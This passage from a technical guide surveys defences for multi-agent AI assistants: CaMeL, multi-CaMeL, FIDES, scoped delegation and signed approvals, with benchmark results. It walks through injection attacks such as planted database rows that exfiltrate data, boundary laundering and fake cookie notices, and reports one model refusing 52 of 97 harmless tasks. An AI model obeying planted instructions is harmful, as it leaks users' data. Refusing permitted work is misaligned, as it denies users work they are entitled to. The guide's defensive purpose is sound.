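1. The department-name field accepts only names from a fixed list, so nobody can store a sentence in it.
2. The database connection becomes read-only, which closes the copying path.
3. The planner writes its plan before any agent reads a table. Ordinary code enforces the order of the steps and takes any email address from the manager's request.
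4. Each request starts with an empty context, so private data from one request cannot end up in a later email.
5. The code sets permissions to match the plan, as in the next table.

| Request | Database access | Email | What the manager loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures, by email | Public table only | One message, to the address in the request | Recipients looked up in the data |
| A question about private data | Both tables | Off | Sending the answer on in the same request |
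| Private data, by email | Both tables | A person approves the final text and address | Speed |

When the manager asks for the smallest department, the database agent now has less access than the manager does. Text planted in another field could still falsify the figure or add a misleading sentence to the colleague's email, but it could not be used to access the social security numbers or add a recipient. The code can also accept only a listed department and a number as the report, and insert them into a standard message. Planted text then can't add a sentence, though every such email will have the same wording.

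Data can still leak when email is switched off. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a reply can leak data through a link that the user clicks or an image that the chat window loads automatically. Answers about private data should therefore appear as plain text.

The redesigned assistant is noticeably less helpful. It cannot update records, and it cannot email "the head of whichever department is smallest" in one step, because that address would come from a table. When a query fails, the planner has to stop and ask instead of finding another way. Approval depends on the reviewer's attention, and tired reviewers approve unsafe actions. If the manager pastes hostile text into the request, the plan may be wrong from the start.

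With these rules in place, the number of agents matters much less. A single agent with the same permissions for each request would be no more able to leak the private table, and it would avoid handovers between agents. A single agent may well be the better design for an assistant with only two tools.

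## Keeping instructions and data apart when agents call each other

The redesigned company assistant is safe partly because its reports contain only a department and a number. Many systems have to pass longer text between agents, such as a summary of customer complaints. They need a way to deliver that text where the user wants it without showing it to any model that chooses actions.

### One model plans and another reads

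*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. The *privileged model* takes the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. The *quarantined model* reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and keeps the untrusted text in named variables.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

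1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as variable 1 and tells the model only the variable's name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of variable 1. The controller inserts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as variable 2 and reports that it is ready.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show variable 2 to the user.

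If the email contains hostile instructions, the quarantined model may follow them, but it can only write a bad summary. Willison allows one exception to the separation. When the quarantined model chooses from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model removes its protection. He also warned against feeding one model's output into another, which is how a planner and its sub-agents normally work.

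The pattern stops injected text from changing which actions the system takes, but not the details of those actions. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes this flaw, which Google DeepMind researchers found. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The privileged model, which never sees the planted text, then sends the document to the attacker.

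### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

The DeepMind researchers' answer was CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Its privileged model turns the user's request into a complete program, written in a restricted form of Python, before either model reads any outside data. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary code, runs the program one step at a time, calling the tools, sending untrusted text to the quarantined model and storing the results.

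The interpreter also tracks *provenance*, which is where each piece of data came from and what it was derived from. It attaches this information to every value as *capabilities*. *CaMeLoT* (2026) summarises these as a record of a value's sources and who may read it. Bob's address came from the meeting notes, so it inherits their untrusted status. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the arguments and their capabilities and determines whether to allow the call. An email policy might allow known addresses and ask the user about any others.

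Somebody has to write and maintain these policies, which is one reason the DeepMind researchers say CaMeL has not fully solved prompt injection. They also suggest using a smaller model for the quarantined role, since extracting data is easier than planning. This saves money but needs care, because the quarantined model is the only one that reads the evidence, and Wang and Mannby's experiments showed how easily a cheaper model can miss a forgery.

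### Control-flow integrity

Peters-Gill and colleagues define precisely what CaMeL guarantees. A *control-flow plan* is a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools the system will call, and in what order, given any results the tools might return. An agent or system has *control-flow integrity* if it can only follow a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The plan can include branches, such as "if the query returns nothing, tell the user". Untrusted data can affect which branch the system takes but cannot add a new one.

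A single CaMeL agent meets this definition because its privileged model writes the plan without receiving any untrusted data. The guarantee depends on the descriptions being trustworthy, so it fails if an attacker can edit them.

CaMeL's policies, not control-flow integrity, govern the values that pass through the plan, such as Bob's address. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their experiments without policies, because the right ones vary from system to system and the choice would have affected the results.

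### Three secure agents and an insecure system

A team might expect a system to be secure if every agent in it runs CaMeL. To show otherwise, Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a planner, a database agent and a notification agent that could send emails and Slack messages. Each was a CaMeL agent, with GPT-5.2 as both its privileged and its quarantined model. The attack works like this:

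1. The user asks for a summary of all the job applicants, to go to Julie on Slack.
2. The planner's privileged model writes a program that gets the records from the database agent, has the quarantined model summarise them and passes the summary to the notification agent.
3. The database agent fetches the records. One contains an instruction to send the applicants' data to an outside email address. Neither the planner's privileged model nor the database agent's sees it, so both programs are the same as they would be without an attack.
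4. The planner's program inserts the summary, which still carries the planted instruction, into the request it sends to the notification agent.
5. The notification agent treats that request as its user's instruction. Its privileged model reads the planted text and writes a program that messages Julie and also emails the data to the attacker.

Each agent followed a plan based on its own user's instruction, as control-flow integrity requires. But the notification agent's "user" was the planner, whose instruction contained a stranger's words. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure *boundary laundering*, because data that one agent treats as untrusted reaches the next agent as a trusted instruction.

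Running CaMeL on each agent stops some attacks. When the researchers tried it on the company assistant's design, the email leak failed in all five trials and the assistant answered ordinary questions as accurately as before. Five trials are few, but the design explains the result. The attacker first has to make the database agent read the private table, but the planted row never reaches that agent's privileged model. In the job-applicant attack, by contrast, the user has already asked for the private data, so the attacker only has to get a copy sent elsewhere.

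### Why the problem is general

Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that this failure is not peculiar to their example. Their proof covers systems arranged as a tree, in which every agent except the top one has a single parent that calls it as a tool. It makes two assumptions about how flexible the agents are, and counts sub-agents as tools:

- For every tool an agent has, some instruction will make the agent call that tool and return the result.
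- For any two tools an agent has, and any input to the first, some instruction will make the agent call the first with that input and then use the result in its call to the second. The two can be the same tool.

The claim is that such a system lacks control-flow integrity if it has more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, even if each agent individually has control-flow integrity. The proof starts with an agent that has the untrusted tool. Since it is not the only agent, it must have either a sub-agent or a parent.

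If the agent has a sub-agent, then under the second assumption, some instruction will make the agent call the untrusted tool and then use the result in its instruction to the sub-agent. The sub-agent bases its plan on the agent's instruction, so its plan depends on untrusted data.

If the agent has a parent, the first assumption implies that some instruction will make the agent call the untrusted tool and return the result. The second assumption implies that a user can get the parent to send that instruction and then call the same agent again with a new instruction that depends on the first result. The agent's second plan therefore depends on untrusted data.

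The company assistant falls under the second case. A manager could ask which department is smallest and who works there. The planner would get the department's name from the database agent and then put it in another instruction to the same agent. The problem can therefore occur even when a planner has only one sub-agent.

The proof shows only that at least one request can break the system, but any planner that writes free-text instructions probably meets its assumptions. Both cases in the proof require a tool's result to end up inside an instruction, which suggests that keeping results out of instructions would be a remedy.

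### Separate channels for instructions and data

The researchers' remedy, *multi-CaMeL*, gives every call between agents two channels. The *message* channel carries an instruction that the sub-agent's privileged model reads, while the *variables* channel carries data that this model never receives.

In the company assistant, a planner running ordinary CaMeL might call the notification agent like this, with the database agent's report pasted in where the braces are:

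```
notification_agent(
    f"Email this figure to Sam: {report}"
)
```

With multi-CaMeL, the call becomes:

```
notification_agent(
    message="Email the figure in 'report' to Sam",
    variables={"report": report},
)
```

The notification agent's privileged model now receives only the sentence in the message. It writes a program that fetches the variable when sending the email, so hostile text in the report can appear in the email but cannot add a recipient or trigger a second email.

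The planner's privileged model writes these calls and is instructed to put anything derived from a tool into the variables. The instruction alone is not enough, because the model may put that data in the message by mistake, which makes the system vulnerable again. The interpreter therefore has to enforce the rule by tracking where each value came from and refusing any call whose message depends on a tool's output. A system of several agents needs this tracking for control-flow integrity, even if it has no policies, whereas a single CaMeL agent needs it only for its policies.

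The interpreter also keeps each value's capabilities attached as the value moves between agents. If a policy allows only managers to receive salary data, the notification agent can then apply that policy to a figure the database agent fetched.

Under these rules, only trusted text determines each agent's plan. In principle, replacing each call to a sub-agent with that sub-agent's plan would produce a single plan for the whole system that untrusted data had not influenced.

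The guarantee covers only tree-shaped systems, in which each sub-agent has one parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues expect the method could extend to sub-agents with several parents, but warn that a sub-agent's history from earlier calls may contain untrusted text and should be kept out of later calls. Systems in which agents talk as equals or share memory would need new rules, because they may lack clear calls where the instruction and data channels can be separated.

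### How well it stops attacks

To test the method, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, a widely used set of prompt-injection tests. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals, set in a simulated office, bank, Slack workspace and travel service. Their version, MultiAgentDojo, divides each setting's tools among sub-agents under a planner. The office, for example, has separate agents for email, the calendar and files. Dividing the tools barely changed how hard the ordinary tasks were. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in its setting gives 949 attack cases per model.

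| Successful attacks | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Running CaMeL on each agent accounted for nearly all the improvement. Only about nine attacks still succeeded across the five models, and every one involved boundary laundering. In one, the user wanted to send Dora feedback on her website, and the website contained an instruction to send someone else a malicious link. The planner pasted the page into its request to the Slack agent, and the Slack agent sent the link.

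So few attacks provide only weak evidence of how much multi-CaMeL adds. The benchmark's attacks were designed for single agents, and an attacker who knew about boundary laundering could target it. The stronger argument for multi-CaMeL is that its design rules out this failure.

The undefended models' results also need careful interpretation. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's low rate may be due more to limited ability than to caution, since it completed only 28 per cent of ordinary tasks. GPT-5.5's rate of zero does not prove that it is immune. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt succeeded against every leading model. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, also note that OpenAI's automated attack system, GPT-Red, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

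### What the separation costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary work using MultiAgentDojo and AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for a planner and four sub-agents. They excluded 29 of AssetOpsBench's 141 tasks because the data needed to complete them did not exist. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Model | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | Each agent | Multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo: no CaMeL | Each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
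|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 67.9 | 91.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 48.2 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 55.4 | 50.9 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3 | 20.5 | 26.8 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |

(Fable 5 refused 52 of MultiAgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks. Its figures there cover only the other 45.)

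On AssetOpsBench, running CaMeL on each agent lowered scores by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered them by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drops were 13.4 points and a further 0.85 points.

Individual models varied a lot around these averages. On AssetOpsBench, GPT-5.5 lost only 8 points in total, while Fable 5 lost about 20, not far below the average for all five models. The strongest models' smaller average loss there is therefore mostly due to GPT-5.5. Their advantage is clearer on MultiAgentDojo, where Fable 5 lost about 7 points and GPT-5.5 about 21, compared with around 50 for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The margins of error are mostly between 5 and 11 points either way, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

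Most of the failures occurred because the agents had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. Sometimes a tool's result showed that the task needed a step the plan did not include. In other cases, a sub-agent that could not find data for the machine or dates in the request returned data for something similar, and the planner's program used it without detecting the substitution. The privileged models also needed detailed descriptions of what each tool returns, because they had to write code to handle results they would never see.

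A completed task was not always done well either. In one published multi-CaMeL run, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to give Dora and another user feedback on their websites. It wrote the compliments, including praise for Dora's "clean design", into its program before any agent had opened the sites. The researchers present the run as one that blocked the attack and completed the task, but the feedback was not based on the websites.

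A real deployment would probably lose more than these figures suggest, because it would also need policies. When Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) switched on CaMeL's policy checks for AgentDojo's banking tasks in *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL's success rate on ordinary tasks fell by half.

### What hostile data can still do

A plan that has to respond to data needs branches, and hostile data can influence which branch the system takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this *branch steering*. The paper studies agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. A sensible plan for them includes closing any cookie notice that appears. An attacker can put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, so that the agent follows its plan and clicks through to the attacker's website.

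Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested this attack in 74 set-ups in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. It succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8 per cent against a version of CaMeL adapted for computer use, so a fixed plan gave almost no protection. Foerster and colleagues had built that version without CaMeL's data policies, which are hard to write for mouse clicks because the same click can open a preview or confirm a payment.

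COBRA, a defence by Zingrillo and colleagues, sets limits for each branch before the agent looks at the screen. It restricts which websites and tools the branch may use and, where a description of the site is available, which operations and values. Ordinary code then checks the web requests that the agent's clicks produce, rather than the clicks themselves. COBRA stopped every attack in the researchers' own benchmark and kept 97 per cent of the agent's success on ordinary tasks. It also blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks from four benchmarks by other teams. It cannot verify whether a branch's condition is true, so an attacker can still choose between outcomes that the user has allowed.

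The same idea would suit the company assistant. If the planner's program has one branch for sending the figure and another for reporting a failed query, the second branch doesn't need the private table or an outside address.

Separating instructions from data also does not make the data true. A false staff count passes through the variables channel like any other value, and a policy that checks where the value came from cannot detect the error.

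Some tasks are also hard to plan in advance. Foerster and colleagues' plans for computer use averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Around half of each plan was fallbacks that a given run never used. Even so, the agents kept at most 57 per cent of the leading models' normal performance. If a user asks an agent to do whatever the latest email requests, the steps come from untrusted text, so no plan written beforehand can include them all.

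The interpreter's tracking also has gaps. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if the customer's secret balance is low. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. If the balance is high, "rich" stays unchanged and still counts as public, even though it now reveals that the balance is high. The program can then use "rich" to decide whether to send an email.

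Multi-CaMeL inherits this gap, so a message could depend on untrusted data without the interpreter detecting it. An attacker would probably find this hard to exploit, since the privileged model writes the program from trusted text and would have to create the flaw by accident. Garby and colleagues avoid the gap with a small programming language for agents that has machine-checked proofs of its information-flow guarantees. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in this language resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs and completed about as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off.

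### Designs that plan one step at a time

Since many of CaMeL's drawbacks come from planning everything in advance, an alternative is to let the model plan as it goes and restrict its actions according to what it has read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which works this way. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that records who may read it. Combined data gets the stricter label of each kind, so a summary of two documents is untrusted if either document is, and only people who may read both documents may read the summary.

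The model's context also has labels. When a tool returns data that would make the context less trusted, FIDES stores the data in a variable. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model process it. If the model reads the variable itself, the context becomes untrusted and the policies block sensitive actions for the rest of the task.

Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model reads the emails and answers yes or no. The main model sees only that answer, which is too short to contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker could still add a false meeting to the calendar but could not make the agent do anything else.

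Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but did not restrict the quarantined model to such short answers. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies, none succeeded against either. The policies therefore provided the security, and hiding data in variables helped the agent complete more tasks under them. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed about 50 per cent of ordinary tasks with policies on, while the basic agent completed 42 per cent with policies and 84 per cent without them.

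The test also gave FIDES an advantage that real systems lack. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels were guaranteed to be correct.

In both CaMeL and FIDES, a quarantined model cannot use tools. This is their main drawback for a planner, because most sub-agents need them. Zhou and colleagues' language-based design removes this limit. A sub-agent keeps its tools, but reading untrusted data lowers its authority to that of the data's source. It also inherits its parent's restrictions, which the parent can tighten for it but not loosen. The agents write their actions as Haskell programs. Haskell can reject many forbidden actions before a program runs, and further checks apply while it runs.

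On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, this design completed roughly twice as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL when both enforced policies. All four models tested resisted the standard attacks without policies, so Zhou and colleagues simulated the worst case by making sub-agents obey the planted instructions. Between 16 and 42 per cent of these attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, while none of the 735 attacks per model succeeded with policies in place. This result is stronger evidence than a low attack success rate on a standard benchmark because it does not depend on the model recognising an attack. However, the policies also blocked legitimate work, and the number of tasks completed under attack fell by 33 to 44 per cent.

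### Labels in current products

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework in May 2026 as an experimental feature. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), any tool that the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public. If a planner calls a sub-agent as an unlabelled tool, the same default would presumably make the sub-agent's report trusted, even if it was based on documents written by strangers. A team using the feature should therefore apply the untrusted label to every sub-agent that reads outside text.

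Labels also have to stay attached to data when it is sent to other companies' tools. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a prototype that sends them with each call over the Model Context Protocol. In one example, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who may not see them yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read a reply based on them, so the agent cannot send it to Marco without asking. Labels can therefore prevent honest mistakes even when no attacker is involved.

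Choosing labels still requires judgement. GitHub's server, which supports the prototype, labels files from private code repositories as trusted. If the company assistant similarly trusted the staff table because it is internal, the junior employee's planted row would pass every check.

A wrong label causes no error message, so a team has to look for it. *Ghost in the Agent* describes a tool that analyses an agent's records after a run and traces how outside text influenced its actions, even where the agent reworded the text or stored it for a later session. In tests on 400 scenarios, the tool detected this influence substantially better than a checker modelled on FIDES. It runs too late to block an attack, but it can find the mislabelled source before the next attack.

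## Checking authority at every handover

Keeping data out of instructions stops a stranger's text from steering a sub-agent, but the sub-agent still cannot tell whether the user authorised the planner's instructions. The planner may have misread the user's request, or an attacker may control the planner. In either case, if the notification agent follows every instruction from the planner, it could send emails the user did not authorise.

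The notification agent can confirm that an instruction came from the planner (*authentication*), but this does not establish that the manager wanted this email to go to this address (*authorisation*). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that a planner is not an inherently trusted decision-maker. It calls for a check when an agent calls a tool, to establish who passed authority to whom and where the content behind the action came from. The labels in CaMeL and FIDES track the content's origin, but the passing of authority needs a separate record.

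### When every agent runs as the user

The quickest way to build an assistant is to give each agent the user's login or a copy of the user's access token. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency, describes several ways in which this goes wrong:

- The logs show the manager's name against everything the agents do, so nobody can later establish who did what.
- Anyone who obtains a copied key or token can use it, and agents carry these across networks and leave them in configuration files and logs.
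- Agents try many routes to a goal, so they are more likely than a person to use access that nobody meant them to need.

Asking the user to approve each step is a weak remedy because people tire of reading the requests. According to the post, an agent that can ask the user questions during a task may ask for a password.

According to Enterprise Security Tech, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners recommends treating every agent as a distinct identity with narrow privileges. The identity lets the logs show which agent took an action, while the narrow privileges limit what the agent can do. A database agent with its own identity but all of the manager's rights can still leak the private table.

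### Authority that can only shrink

*Attenuation* is the rule that authority may shrink but never grow at each step of delegation, meaning each time one agent passes a task to another. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, writes it as a formula:

```
S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)
```

The parties in the chain are p₀ (the user), p₁ (the planner), p₂ (a sub-agent) and so on. Each party has a *scope*, S, which lists the resources, types of action and classes of data it may use, along with forbidden combinations of actions. The overlap of two scopes, written ⊓, keeps only the permissions found in both, but every prohibition found in either. Each agent therefore gets only what its parent's scope and its own role both allow. Ordinary software calculates the overlap, so an agent cannot widen its own scope.

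Suppose the manager asks the company assistant to find the smallest department and email the figure to Sam. The manager and the database agent are each allowed to read both tables. The overlap of their permissions therefore includes the private table, so the formula alone would let the agent read it to answer a question about public data.

The chain therefore has to start from the task instead of the manager's full rights. Muruaga does this with an *intent specification*, which whoever starts the session fixes in advance and no model can change. For this request it would allow reading the public table and emailing Sam:

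| Agent | Scope from its parent | Its own role | Resulting scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Read public table, email Sam | Delegate reading of either table, and email | Read public table, email Sam |
| Database agent | Read public table, email Sam | Read either table | Read public table |
| Notification agent | Read public table, email Sam | Send email | Email Sam |

A planted row can still persuade the database agent to query the private table, but the database will refuse the query.

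Someone or something has to decide that the request needs only the public table. Muruaga's tests used keywords chosen for each setting to make such decisions. If the planner decides, it must do so before any agent reads outside data, and a planner controlled by an attacker could still request too much access. A safer default for the company assistant would be to keep the private table closed until the manager opens it for a particular request.

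The planner's role also has to include every permission its sub-agents might need, because any permission it lacks would be excluded from the overlap. The planner then holds permissions for tools it should never use directly, so the software has to treat permission to delegate an action as separate from permission to perform it.

### What a delegation record contains

An agent's own account of its scope is worth little, so the system needs a signed record that accompanies the task. Muruaga calls this an authorisation envelope. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, a proposed trust protocol for agents that may belong to different organisations, use a chain of signed credentials. A record for the database agent could combine the two like this:

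| Question | Entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The manager, through the planner | Work that nobody can trace to a person |
| For which task? | The identifier of this request | Reuse of the record for another request |
| With what scope? | Read the public table, no further delegation | Queries on the private table |
| Until when? | Five minutes from now, and no later than the planner's record | Use of a stolen record next week |
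| How can someone revoke it? | Cancelling the planner's record cancels this one too | A sub-agent carrying on after its planner has stopped |

A *signature* protects these entries. Software computes it from the record and a secret key, so if an agent changes the scope, the signature no longer matches. The type of signature matters in a system with many agents because some schemes use the same key to sign and to check, which lets any component that can check a record also forge one. InterSAGE uses public-key signatures, which a component can check without being able to produce them.

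Revocation works only if the tool looks up the record's current status. A tool that checks only the signature will accept a cancelled record until it expires, which is a good reason to keep expiry times short.

Muruaga adds a separate *approval token* for high-impact actions. Impact depends on how irreversible, far-reaching and sensitive an action is. Each token works once and contains a fingerprint of the exact action, target and details. If the manager approves an email to Sam and an agent then changes the recipient, the fingerprint no longer matches and the email is not sent.

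### A compromised reviewer in front of an independent check

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tests signed tokens and a policy check on a system with four agents. A supervisor passes each task to the other three in a fixed order. The researcher retrieves documents, the validator reviews the proposed action, and the executor carries it out on a database of 1,000 email records. Only the researcher and the validator use a language model (Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters). The supervisor is ordinary code, so the study does not test a planner that makes its own decisions.

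The researchers wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran them three times in each main condition. With the checks on, the executor needed the validator's approval, a signed single-use token for that task, and a pass from a *policy check*. A policy check is ordinary code, outside any language model, that tests whether a proposed action is allowed.

One attack replaced the validator with a routine that approved everything and held the signing key, so it could produce valid tokens. In the other, the validator was genuine, but the researcher retrieved a document with a false claim that the task already had approval.

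| Attack | Checks | Unsafe tasks carried out | Unsafe tasks the validator approved | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator replaced | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Validator replaced | On | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| False approval in a document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| False approval in a document | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
| False approval in a document, with a filter | On | 0% | 4.2% | 7.4% |

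Every approval the replaced validator forged led to an unsafe action when the checks were off, but none did when they were on, although the validator was just as compromised. A team that counted only unsafe actions would conclude that the attack had failed and might never find out that its validator was approving everything.

The drop from 100 per cent to zero is weak evidence because the test's design made both figures nearly certain. The replaced validator always approved, and the policy came from the same safe and unsafe labels that the researchers used for scoring. They therefore repeated the test with a short hand-written list of permitted actions that did not use the labels, and again no unsafe action got through. However, the same group wrote the list and the tasks, so the test shows little about how easily another team could write a correct policy.

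The researchers also tested each check separately against the replaced validator. The policy check alone worked as well as both together. The token alone was no better than having no checks, because the attacker could sign valid tokens. In the researchers' words, "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". This comparison used a single run of the 60 tasks, and every attacker in it held the key. Tokens should still stop an attacker without the key from forging or reusing an approval, but the study did not measure that.

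The false approval in a document never caused an unsafe action, even with the checks off, because the validator flagged the claim as suspicious. The validator was so strict that it also rejected about half of the safe tasks. The policy check did not cause these rejections, since it can only block what the validator has already approved. It did not reduce them either. The fall in the rejection rate from 59.3 to 49.1 per cent is well within the variation between runs, as the second figure ranged from 28 to 70 per cent.

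To reduce the false blocking, the researchers added a filter between the researcher agent and the validator. The filter makes one more call to the same model, deletes any claim that another agent has already approved the task, and keeps the rest of the text. It removed 97.2 per cent of the false claims, and the share of safe tasks blocked fell to 7.4 per cent. But without those claims as an obvious warning sign, the validator approved a few unsafe tasks, which the policy check then stopped. The filter is a reasonable addition only because the policy check can catch such tasks.

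The planted claim was easy to spot, and the researchers warn that a subtler one could get past both the filter and the validator. They also tested only one model, one design and 13 types of action. The policy check should be less sensitive to the wording of an attack because it never reads the retrieved documents.

### Delegation budgets and forbidden combinations

The policy check in that experiment evaluated each action separately, so it would miss the company assistant's email leak, which combines two permitted actions. Muruaga's system routes every tool call through a gateway, ordinary software that records which types of action the session has already used. If the policy forbids reading private data and sending email in the same session, the gateway blocks whichever comes second, even if a different agent attempts it.

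The gateway can also forbid longer sequences, such as reading a confidential file, copying it somewhere else and sending the copy to a colleague. Muruaga proves that no forbidden outcome can occur if the list of forbidden combinations includes, for each outcome, one that the outcome requires, and the gateway checks actions one at a time. Checking one at a time matters when a planner runs sub-agents in parallel, because two simultaneous checks could each pass before either action is recorded.

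Each session also has a *delegation budget* with six ceilings:

- how many times agents can pass the task on
- the total potential damage, or *blast radius*
- the number of irreversible effects
- the sensitivity of the data
- how far the task can combine actions across domains
- the computing cost

A sub-agent's limits can never be higher than its parent's, and whatever the parent has already used counts against the sub-agent's limits from the start.

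Muruaga's example scores show how the blast-radius ceiling might work. A calendar entry scores 0.14, a customer's personal record 0.72 and an external email 0.78. By default, the ceiling falls to 70 per cent at each handover, so a starting ceiling of 2 becomes 1.4 for the planner and 0.98 for a sub-agent. Suppose the company assistant counts both sub-agents' actions against one total. A public lookup scored like a calendar entry, followed by an email, comes to 0.92, which is within the limit. A customer's personal record followed by an email comes to 1.50, so the gateway would refuse the email. These numbers are illustrative, and a real team would have to justify its own.

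Muruaga tested the rules on 544 data-stealing attacks from InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents with tools, and the rules blocked every one. This test used no model and only checked whether the rules would block the attacker's tool call. A test on AgentDojo used a live model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but inserted the attacker's call straight after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result did not depend on whether the model could resist persuasion.

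| Attacker's goal on AgentDojo | Success without the rules | Success with them |
|---|---|---|
| Send data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Delete something | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Make an unwanted change | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The rules also blocked legitimate work. In separate runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve them. The checks took less than a millisecond. Muruaga designed the adaptive attacks in the study and reports no results from a working deployment, so the figures show that the mechanism enforces its rules, but they don't measure how well it would resist an outside attacker.

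### Limits built into an agent's credentials

A gateway enforces only its current policy, which an administrator can loosen by mistake. InterSAGE therefore puts an upper limit on permissions into each agent's signed credential. The developer declares the most permissions the agent could need, the company running it chooses a subset, and a registry checks and signs the result. When two agents work together, their session gets only the permissions that both credentials and the receiving agent's policy allow. Even if that policy accidentally permits every tool, the session cannot exceed the signed limits.

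A planner that creates a sub-agent has to request a credential for it. The software rejects the request if the requested scope goes beyond the planner's or the chain of delegation is too long. The new credential expires no later than the planner's, stays within the same organisation, and stops working if someone revokes the planner's. Inherited tools were one of the problems Cai and colleagues found in OpenClaw. These rules would limit the tools a new agent inherits, but they would not remove planted instructions from the context it copies.

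InterSAGE's signed limit still holds if someone edits the policy badly, but not if someone steals the registry's key. The policy check in Safin and colleagues' experiment still works after the key is stolen, provided the policy is correct. Designers of a system that handles sensitive data have good reason to use both.

The evidence for InterSAGE is much thinner, however. Zou and colleagues present a design without performance tests, and they give InterSAGE full marks in every row of their comparison table. The design also relies on every agent having a protected component that holds its key and refuses improper requests to sign.

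### What A2A and MCP provide

Most teams will build on existing protocols such as Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents pass tasks to one another. A2A version 1.0 requires a server to check authorisation on every operation, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). The check comes before any lookup that could reveal whether a task exists, so one caller cannot list or cancel another's tasks.

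A2A agents can also sign the cards that describe their abilities, which makes it harder to register a fake agent under a copied description. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that a valid signature shows who signed the card and that nobody has altered it, but not that the agent is safe or approved. It also notes that A2A messages do not carry the user's identity and that each server applies its own authorisation rules. Zou and colleagues add that the protocol has no standard form for a chain of delegation. If the company assistant used A2A, the database agent could verify that the planner had called it, but the developers would have to add their own record of the manager's request.

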